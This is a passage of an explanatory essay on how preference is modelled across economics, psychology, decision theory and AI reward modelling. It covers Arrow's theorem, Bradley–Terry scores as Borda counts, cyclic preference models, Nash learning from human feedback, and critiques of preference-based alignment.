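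Kanwal and Tran propose asking instead whether the person would endorse what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with. This test protects Ana from an app that gives in to her impulses and leaves her with regrets. But it can't be used to choose between jazz and pop, because after a year of either she would be glad the app had played it. An app could even pass the test by changing her until she approved. Kanwal and Tran therefore add limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. In this example the choice would depend on those limits, and neither of Ana's rankings determines where to set them.

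### Three annotators and no ordering

Each of Ana's rankings, early or late, is at least an ordering. A group of people with perfectly good orderings may not have one. Suppose three annotators rank three responses to a prompt:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Suppose Ana and Carla prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox of voting in 1785.

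A reward model must nevertheless give each response a score. Suppose each annotator compares every pair once, and developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the nine comparisons. If the model predicts more or fewer wins for a response than it actually had, a small change to that response's score would improve the fit, so at the best fit the predicted and actual numbers of wins are equal. Each response takes part in six comparisons and wins three. If the scores were unequal, the model would predict more than three wins for the highest-scoring response. All three scores must therefore be equal, as with Ana's cyclic choices of drinks, although no annotator is indifferent between any two responses.

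The tie also depends on comparing each pair equally often. If every annotator compares A with B twice and the other pairs once, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. None of the annotators ranks the options in that order, which comes entirely from how often the developers showed each pair.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, so one might hope that a better method would always produce an ordering. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can do so while meeting a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them in their usual form:

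- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for any combination of individual weak orderings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a weak ordering.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one whose strict preferences the group always follows.

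No method satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite group of two or more people. Majority voting fails the second condition, as the example of the three annotators shows.

The proof uses Condorcet's pattern of rankings. A set of people is decisive if, for any alternatives X and Y, the group ranks X above Y whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the others think. By weak Pareto, the set of all the people is decisive. Suppose a decisive set is divided into two parts, where everyone in the first part has Ana's ranking, everyone in the second has Ben's, and everyone outside the set has Carla's. Both parts rank B above C, so the group does too. If the group also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part on that pair, although everyone else ranks C above A. If it does not, then C ranks at least as high as A, so B, which ranks above C, must also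 rank above A. The group then agrees with the second part on A and B, although everyone else ranks A above B.

A set that gets its way against everyone else on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose a set gets its way on X over Y, and its members rank X first, Y second and Z third, while everyone else ranks Y above both X and Z. The group ranks X above Y because the set gets its way, and Y above Z because everyone does, so it ranks X above Z. The argument doesn't depend on how the others rank X against Z, so by independence the set always gets its way on that pair. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. One of the two parts is therefore decisive, and we can divide it again. The process ends with a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

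Arrow's method takes only rankings as input, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that more methods become available if utilities are comparable between people, but annotators' choices alone do not make them comparable.

Some political theorists have concluded that the will of the people is an illusion. According to lecture slides from the ICMS, a mathematics centre in Edinburgh, Arrow did not believe that a society has preferences. He saw the group's ranking as a contingency plan, which gives a second choice if the first is not feasible. A company can use a reward model's ranking in this way without supposing that its annotators share a preference.

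### What a pooled reward model represents

Textbook accounts of reward modelling usually describe one evaluator. Zeng and colleagues, for example, treat the data as the choices of a "decision maker" with complete and transitive preferences. When the data come from many people, the fitted scores still form a weak ordering, so the method must violate at least one of the other conditions in Arrow's theorem.

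In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that ordinary preference learning produces these scores by combining "hidden contexts" according to a voting rule called the Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the annotators are or what their instructions were. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it.

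The result follows because fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If all pairs occur equally often, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. A response's wins across all pairs and annotators are its Borda points.

Suppose five annotators compare a frank answer to a medical question, a cautious answer and a refusal:

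| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | frank | cautious | refusal |
| Two | cautious | refusal | frank |

The frank answer beats each of the others by three votes to two. But it gets six Borda points, while the cautious answer gets seven and the refusal gets two. The Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.2 for the frank answer, 1.5 for the cautious one and 0 for the refusal, so the reward model ranks the cautious answer first. It predicts that annotators will choose the frank answer over the cautious one 42% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time.

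If the developers had left the refusal out of the comparisons, the frank answer would have scored higher than the cautious one. The pooled ranking of two responses therefore depends on whether a third is included, which violates Arrow's independence condition. Ranking the cautious answer first may still be reasonable, since nobody ranks it last and some people would consider it the fairest choice. But the developers have in effect adopted a voting rule, and they influence its outcome when they choose which responses to show.

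In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues tested reward learning against two axioms from voting theory. The first, the Pareto condition, requires that a response everyone prefers to another should score higher. The second requires the learned scores to match the majority's preferences when those preferences form a consistent ranking that some available reward function can represent. They proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model can violate both axioms, as can a broad class of similar methods. The five annotators illustrate a violation of the second axiom, since the majority ranks the frank answer first, the cautious answer second and the refusal third.

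Violations of the first axiom are more surprising, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has more Borda points. They arise when the model cannot score each response separately. Ge and colleagues assume that it calculates scores from features the responses share, such as length or politeness, so changing the weight of one feature changes many scores at once. The weights that fit best overall may therefore reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues also constructed a method that satisfies both axioms, so Arrow's theorem does not make these failures unavoidable.

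### Finding the groups within a pool

Developers could avoid a single compromise ranking if they knew which annotators shared which preferences. A record of separate pairs may not contain this information. Consider two pools of annotators, each divided into equal halves:

| Pool | One half | The other half | Response that nobody ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| Second | B, A, C | C, A, B | A |

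In both pools, every pair splits evenly. If each annotator compares only one pair, no amount of data will distinguish the pools, even though a developer looking for an acceptable compromise should choose B in the first and A in the second. If each annotator ranks all three responses, the difference is obvious, because everyone in the first pool ranks B in the middle and everyone in the second ranks A there.

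Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2025. Pairwise comparisons are not generally enough to identify hidden annotator types, but under their assumptions rankings of three or more responses are. Raheja and Pochhi report a similar result, though they say only that such rankings are necessary. With suitable data, developers can estimate the types and train a separate policy for each, or one policy that adapts to the user's type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one.

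Disagreement in the data does not always mean that there are different types of annotator. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between annotators from disagreement that arises when annotators with no clear preference must still choose. Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time. It could be that 60% of them firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that 20% firmly prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and choose at random.

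The paper considers learning more by repeating questions and letting annotators abstain. In the first case, everyone would give the same answer twice and nobody would abstain. In the second case, only 60% would give the same answer twice, and 80% would abstain. For a developer, training a separate policy for the people who chose B makes sense only in the first case.

### Scores that allow cycles

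Another response to disagreement is to keep a single model of the pool but drop the requirement that it produce an ordering. As Shafer did, the model gives a score s(y, z) to each pair rather than to each response. The score is positive if annotators tend to prefer y to z. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that s(z, y) = −s(y, z), and the logistic function turns it into a probability.

Early versions processed every pair of responses separately, which takes 4,950 runs for 100 responses. The General Preference Model (GPM) processes each response once and represents it as a vector, or list of numbers. A fixed formula then combines two vectors into a score. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and s(y, z) is the sine of the angle from y to z. Put A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each is 120° from the next, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87.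 Multiplying these scores by 0.8 and applying the logistic function gives a probability of two-thirds for each, which matches the three annotators.

This version cannot add a fourth response that beats the other three. All three would have to lie within the half-circle ahead of the fourth, but they are spread evenly around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer vectors help, but that for any vector length there is some cycle to which the model cannot add a response that beats every member.

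Their solution is to split the score into two parts. One is a difference between ordinary scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the other represents cycles. The split rests on a theorem from game theory. For a finite set of responses, one gives each response its average score against all of them, including a zero against itself, and treats whatever the differences between these averages leave unexplained as the cyclic part. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by only 0.5. The averages are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C:

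| Pair | Score | Difference between averages | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C against A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The preferences in this example are transitive, but they have a cyclic part, which explains why A beats C by a smaller margin than it beats B. In the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, all the averages are zero and the whole score is cyclic.

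Huang and colleagues first tested their hybrid model on artificial data, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. It learned to recognise the best response faster than the GPM and reached a higher final accuracy. They then trained each kind of model on a standard set of comparisons and measured its average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test in which the model must pick the best of four responses:

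| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Best GPM | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Best hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid gains 1.7 percentage points over Bradley–Terry on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger one. These gains are weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles, because most of the test concerns telling good responses from bad ones, which an ordinary score can do. Much of the gain depends on a component that adjusts the strength of the cyclic part to each prompt. Without it, the hybrid built on Gemma scores 56.49%, barely more than the best GPM. The theory also requires the cyclic part to average to zero, but Huang and colleagues found that theirs did not, so it may have captured some ordinary differences in quality.

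Even when such a model fits perfectly, the cycle is a property of the pool. Ana, Ben and Carla each have transitive preferences, so a score that puts A above B, B above C and C above A describes none of them.

### Nash learning

Without an ordering, there may be no best response for the policy to aim at. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 as an alternative. They treat training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the response that annotators prefer. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

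max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that annotators prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of the game. Annotators prefer its responses to those of any other policy at least half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

For the three annotators, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives C, and policies that always give B or always give C can be beaten just as often. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. Against a policy that always gives A, for example, the equilibrium policy ties when it gives A, wins a third of the time when it gives B, and wins two-thirds of the time when it gives C, for an average of one half. The Bradley–Terry scores of the three responses are equal, so they would leave the starting model's probabilities unchanged, even if it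 gave A nine times out of ten.

In practice, developers add a penalty to Nash learning for drifting from the starting model, as they do in ordinary reward training. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that, with this penalty, Nash learning gives the same policy as reward training when score differences fully explain the preferences, and nearly the same policy when they almost do. The benefit of Nash learning therefore depends on how large the cyclic part of the preferences is.

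Koriyama and Liang also question whether preparing for the strongest possible opponent is the right goal, because it makes the method more pessimistic than reward training. They propose starting with one response and repeatedly replacing it at random with another that people tend to prefer. They prove that the resulting mixture of responses converges and is close to the Nash policy when the cyclic part is small.

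Huang and colleagues compared preference models in a self-play method that approximates the equilibrium. They trained Gemma 2 9B and counted how often an OpenAI model preferred its answers to those of a fixed competitor on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for length. The win rate was 38.4% before training, 48.8% after self-play with Bradley–Terry preferences, and 52.2% after self-play with their hybrid model and a training schedule that emphasises the transitive part at first. About three-quarters of the improvement came with a preference model that cannot represent cycles. Since both trained versions used self-play, the comparison does not measure how much Nash learning adds to ordinary reward training.

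Nash learning also changes whose preferences prevail. When one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always gives that response. For the five annotators, this is the frank answer, which two of them rank last. Reward training with the Bradley–Terry model instead follows the pool's Borda ranking, which favours the cautious answer. To give both groups their first choice, a developer would need a policy that distinguishes between them.

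## Whether one structure fits every discipline

People can agree on how each of the five annotators ranks the frank answer and the cautious one while disagreeing about which should win. The formula A ≽ᵢₖ B describes those rankings, just as it describes Ana's ranking of tea and coffee. This suggests that whenever an economist, psychologist, decision theorist or builder of a reward model writes "A is preferred to B", we can specify a set of alternatives, an evaluator i and a context k such that the statement means A ≻ᵢₖ B, where ≽ᵢₖ is an ordering of those alternatives.

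| Discipline | Alternatives | Evaluator | Context | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | bundles of goods, lotteries | a consumer or household | held fixed, or built into the alternatives | purchases and other choices |
| Psychology | gambles, products, samples of handwriting | a participant in an experiment | the task, the menu and the frame | choices, prices and ratings |
| Decision theory | lotteries, acts, propositions | an idealised rational agent | the agent's beliefs | axioms and hypothetical choices |
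| Reward modelling | responses, trajectories | an annotator or a pool of annotators | the prompt and the instructions | comparisons of pairs |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no unified treatment yet meets the needs of every discipline. The thesis is false if "ordering" means a weak ordering, which must be complete and transitive, because Ana may have no ranking of teaching against translating, and the majority preferences of three annotators can form a cycle. A more defensible version requires only a two-place relation and treats completeness and transitivity as assumptions that each discipline can add and test.

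An ordering also leaves out how often the evaluator chooses A, but the disciplines share a formula for this too. Luce's rule for choice probabilities became the logit formula in economics, and AI researchers call a version of it Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this version multiplies every utility by a number β. Choices are completely random when β is zero and approach perfect maximisation as β grows.

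### One utility rule for 26 price lists

A shared formula does not show that a person's preferences about risk, delay and fairness have anything in common. Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, looked for a connection between such preferences in data from 1,000 American adults who each completed 26 price lists. In every row of a price list, the participant chooses between two options, such as a lottery ticket and a sum of money that grows from row to row. Her answer is the row at which she switches from one option to the other. The lists covered eight domains, including known risks, delayed payments, losses, and divisions of money between oneself and someone else.

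Economists usually write a separate utility function for each domain. Aguiar instead used TabFM, a model that predicts missing entries in tables. Google had trained it only on artificial tables. TabFM predicted a participant's answer to one list from her answers to other lists, some facts about her, and the answers of 100 other people, including their answers to that list.

In one test on 100 participants set aside for this purpose, Aguiar hid all of each participant's answers in one domain. TabFM's forecasts came within two rows of the actual answer 50.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the median answer. When Aguiar filled each participant's record with answers from different people, accuracy fell to 32.0%. A person's choices in some domains therefore help predict her choices in others.

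Aguiar then added a utility function. Just before making a forecast, TabFM represents the participant and the list as 2,048 numbers. Aguiar compressed these to 128 and combined them in a weighted sum, which gives an ideal point μ between 0 and 1. If an answer takes the first option in a share s of the rows, its utility is −|s − μ|. On a list with ten rows and an ideal point of 0.63, taking the first option six times has a utility of −0.03 and taking it seven times has −0.07, so the model predicts six. The weights are the same for every person and every list. Across 800 participants, the forecasts compared as follows:

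| Forecast | Within two rows of the actual answer |
|---|---|
| Median answer to the same list | 40.4% |
| One utility rule for all eight domains | 65.8% |
| The same kind of rule, fitted without the domain it predicts | 63.2% |
| TabFM's own forecast | 71.0% |

These results are weaker evidence for a common utility function than they appear. We can write any forecast as a utility function of this form by making the forecast the ideal point. Because the ideal point can differ for every person and every list, any possible result would fit this form.

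The finding that one set of weights works in all eight domains is substantive, but it may not be specific to preferences. TabFM uses a single function to turn its 2,048 numbers into a forecast, whatever the table is about. The numbers that produce high forecasts may therefore be similar whether the list concerns risk or delay, and that alone could explain the finding. Fitting the same kind of rule to tables of house prices or rainfall would help to show whether preferences have anything to do with it.

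Leaving out a domain is also a milder test than it sounds, because Aguiar left it out only when fitting the weights. TabFM still received 100 people's answers to the list it had to predict, and the participant's own answers to other lists in the same domain. In an exploratory test with no answers from the target domain, TabFM's average error was 27.7% of the length of the list, compared with 28.1% for a median pooled from the other domains and 27.6% for Extra Trees, a standard statistical method.

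The random part of the model remains untested, because the forecasts use only the answer with the highest utility. For a list of 11 possible answers with the ideal point in the middle, Aguiar's formula gives the best answer a probability of 12%, barely above the 9% expected if people chose at random. Aguiar does not claim that these probabilities are accurate. The utility function also ranks answers to one list rather than the options themselves, so it does not show whether a participant prefers a particular lottery to a particular delayed payment.

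### How far a person's preferences go together

Aguiar used data that Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) had collected for *Econographics*, a study of which kinds of economic behaviour go together. They reduced 21 measures, including generosity, patience, risk-taking and overconfidence, to six components that account for 60% of the variation. Some components cross domains. For example, people who dislike unequal divisions of money also tend to offer less for a lottery ticket. But Chapman and colleagues know of no existing theory that predicts the whole pattern.

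Their result on lottery tickets is the hardest to reconcile with a single ordering. They asked people for the lowest price they would accept for a ticket and the highest price they would pay for one. If a person's ranking depends only on what she ends up with, the two prices should be nearly equal for small sums, so people who ask high prices should also offer them. Yet the correlation between the two prices was −0.11, which is not clearly different from zero, even after a correction for measurement error. To keep an ordering for each person, we have to include in the context whether she already owns the ticket.

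Aguiar's utility rule reproduces much of the pattern in these data. It ranks the 66 correlations among 12 of the measures in nearly the right order, though it overstates their average size (0.27 instead of 0.17). This does not show that a single preference underlies all the measures, because a forecast can use any regular relationship between answers, including a negative one.

Psychologists and economists both measure attitudes to risk, so their methods can be compared. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. These were questions about attitudes, tasks such as choosing between gambles, and questions about how often people smoked, drank or did other risky things. The average correlation was 0.20 between two measures of attitude, 0.08 between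 two tasks, and 0.06 between a measure of attitude and a task.

The attitude questions nevertheless shared a general factor, which extended to risky activities such as smoking. In *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this factor has a reliability of 0.85 over six months among 109 people who retook the tests. Self-reports therefore seem to measure something stable, but most of the tasks do not measure the same thing.

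Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found a similar pattern across 358 measures and 579,114 people. Measures correlated at 0.17 on average, and at about 0.1 or less when they were of different types. Noise explains part of this. They estimated a reliability of 0.25 for tasks and 0.61 for attitude questions, so the correlation between the two could not exceed √(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.39, even if they measured the same trait. But 0.1 is only about a quarter of that maximum, and reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures.

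Low correlations undermine the assumption that choices between lotteries and answers to a questionnaire reveal the same "risk preference", but they do not show that people lack orderings. Someone who loves climbing and hates gambling may still have complete and transitive preferences. In a population where many people have such mixed tastes, a measure of one activity would not predict the other.

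### Slots that can hold anything

The unifying thesis that preference is an ordering relative to an evaluator will fit any behaviour if theorists have enough freedom in how they specify the alternatives, evaluator and context. For example, they could let the ordering change with every menu, or redescribe the alternatives whenever two choices seem to conflict.

If people can make mistakes, even more preferences are consistent with the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018, in a result cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that an AI system inferring a person's preferences and errors together from her behaviour cannot rule out that she is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. This holds even if the system favours simpler explanations.

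Defenders of the thesis can answer that A ≽ᵢₖ B is a form for stating hypotheses, which become testable once someone specifies the alternatives, evaluator and context and keeps them fixed. Tversky found cycles because he asked the same students about the same five gambles many times. He could not have found any if he had counted each session as a new context and each presentation of a gamble as a new alternative.

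The shared form also lets one discipline use results from another. Arrow proved his theorem with voters in mind, but the proof uses only their rankings, so it applies equally to annotators. This is useful, but the four disciplines can share notation and theorems without studying the same thing.

### Choosing and being better off

Economists use preferences both to explain what people choose and to judge what makes them better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument, citing a 1977 article by Amartya Sen, that one ordering can hardly do both. People's choices reflect their concern for others, their views on justice and their commitment to traditions and ideals. An ordering that explains these choices has to include all of this, whereas we expect a person's view of her own welfare to be about herself.

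Suppose Ana has saved £50 for a winter coat but gives it to flood victims. Her choice ranks giving above the coat. If the same ordering measured her welfare, giving the money away would have made her better off. The same would hold for any choice made with full knowledge of the consequences, so nobody could knowingly make a sacrifice.

Philosophers who base welfare on preferences usually filter or correct those preferences first. Some leave out malicious preferences. Others use the preferences a person would have if she were calm, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning, although these are hard to determine. Some economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction.

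Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering does not determine what counts as full information or which conditions to exclude. Each correction therefore relies on an outside judgement about what is good for people. If somebody other than Ana makes that judgement, it may also be paternalistic.

These problems count against using one ordering for two purposes, but not against using a separate ordering for each. Ana's total preference is to give the money away, while her partial preference, judged by her own comfort, is for the coat. An economist who wants to predict her choices needs her total preference, and one who wants to measure her welfare may need something closer to her partial preference.

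But this defence makes the thesis less informative. On some views, welfare consists of food, shelter and health, so "Ana is better off with the coat" can be true whatever Ana thinks. The comparison then has the structure of a preference but no evaluator. "At least as tall as" is also a weak ordering, so a relation can have this structure without being a preference.

The difference between choice and welfare also matters for AI systems that learn from behaviour. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an "engagement metric" in a recommender system. A system that treats every choice as a preference will count compulsive scrolling as evidence that the user wants to scroll.

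### Reasons and values

Another objection is that an ordering leaves out why anyone holds it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They attribute four claims to this approach:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
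- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a theory of what people care about should not start with preferences. It also questions whether a single number can represent values that people cannot weigh on one scale.

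Edelman and colleagues give examples of what an ordering omits. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be giving in to social pressure, but her ranking is the same in either case. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks content moderation higher to protect human dignity. The two orderings show that the groups disagree, but they leave out the arguments that might resolve the disagreement.

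How much the reasons behind a preference matter depends on how the ordering is used. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a short, honest response to a long, flattering one, Ana because it is honest and Ben because it is short. We can predict their choice between these two without knowing their reasons. But if the alternatives are a long, honest response and a short, flattering one, Ana will choose the honest one and Ben the short one. A ranking of all four responses would have revealed this difference between Ana and Ben, but no annotator can rank every response a chatbot might give. To extend a ranking to new cases, developers therefore need some account of people's reasons, or a model that learns an equivalent.

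Formal accounts of preference already represent some reasons. Savage and Jeffrey start from a person's preferences and work out beliefs and utilities that fit them, so they can represent someone as exercising because she expects it to keep her healthy. Dietrich and List derive a person's ranking from the properties she cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest using CP-nets, utilities with several dimensions, and models in which evaluative concepts are inputs to decisions. Since all these accounts compare alternatives, the criticism counts against treating preferences as basic, but not against the relation ≽.

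Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for AI. They think an AI assistant should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Developers might still rank responses by how well they meet those standards, but the ranking would be partial. They criticise developers for often confusing judgements about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account.

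Edelman and colleagues propose replacing orderings with "thick models of value", which would represent how values support one another and distinguish values from addictions and passing fads. The researchers acknowledge that such models are mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. A high figure is unsurprising, because they found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers, most of them about training AI on human comparisons.

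Two other findings are more informative, because all 94 papers concern values. 79% of them did not define values, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values an AI system should follow. Smart and colleagues also classified 66% of the papers as having a "thin" conception of value (detached from its social setting), but that figure is much less reliable because pairs of readers agreed only 53% of the time.

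### One concept, several concepts or a more general formalism

Differences in what people rank are not evidence that "preference" is one word for several concepts. "Heavier than" has the same meaning for letters and for ships, and "prefers" can have the same meaning for drinks and for lotteries. A better test for separate concepts is whether two statements that seem to conflict can both be true. "Ana prefers to give the money away" and "Ana would be better off with the coat" can both be true, so choice and welfare require separate concepts.

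On the alternative view, the disciplines have different models of one concept, comparative evaluation. This view better explains the disputes over the axioms. An economist who assumes completeness and a philosopher who rejects it seem to disagree about what preferences are like. If the axioms gave the word "preference" its meaning, as Angner's view suggests, the philosopher might just be using the word for something else.

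Preference reversals also fit the view that there is one concept of preference with several models. Lichtenstein and Slovic's results were surprising because choices and prices were supposed to measure the same ranking. This view works less well for a pool of annotators, because the pooled scores may not match any one person's evaluation.

Alternatively, orderings may be a special case of something more general. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) represents a person's goal by a selection function. Its input is a decision problem, described by a function p that gives the outcome p(x) of each possible move x. Its output is the set of moves that meet the goal. For someone who maximises utility, these are the moves whose outcomes have the highest utility.

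Selection functions can also represent goals that do not involve maximising anything. For example, a diner may always order the second most expensive wine on the list. One selection function can represent this habit, whereas Kalai and colleagues needed several orderings to explain a similar habit with slices of cake. Another person may choose the most profitable legal activity unless an illegal one pays more than some threshold. If the legal activities pay £100 and £300 and the illegal one pays £1,000, this person takes the £1,000 if their threshold is £500, but the £300 if it is £5,000.

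Hedges and colleagues also describe a judge who wants only to have voted for the winner. Suppose three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority. If the other two vote for A, then A wins whatever this judge does, so the judge should vote for A. If the other two disagree, this judge decides the result, and either vote meets the goal. In both cases, the selection function returns the votes x for which the winner, p(x), equals x.

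An economist could instead give the judge a utility of 1 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise. The prediction would be the same, but the economist would have to work out the result of each vote before assigning the utilities. Hedges and colleagues argue that this hides the judge's actual goal and that such utilities have to be constructed separately for each problem.

The more general formalism has less content because it rules out fewer patterns of choice. With two possible votes and two possible winners, there are four functions p. For each of them, a selection function can return the first vote, the second or both, which gives 3⁴ = 81 selection functions. The general formalism allows all 81, but only three of them come from ranking the winners, with A above B, B above A, or the two level.

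A selection function also need not rank the moves it does not select. If a diner orders the second most expensive wine, we still don't know how she ranks the others. Reward training needs that information because it uses a score for every response. Hedges and colleagues offer their framework as a common language for models of choice, and do not recommend one model over another. The framework suits rules of thumb and social norms well, but an ordering with explicit slots makes more definite predictions for consumers, experimental participants and annotators who compare alternatives.
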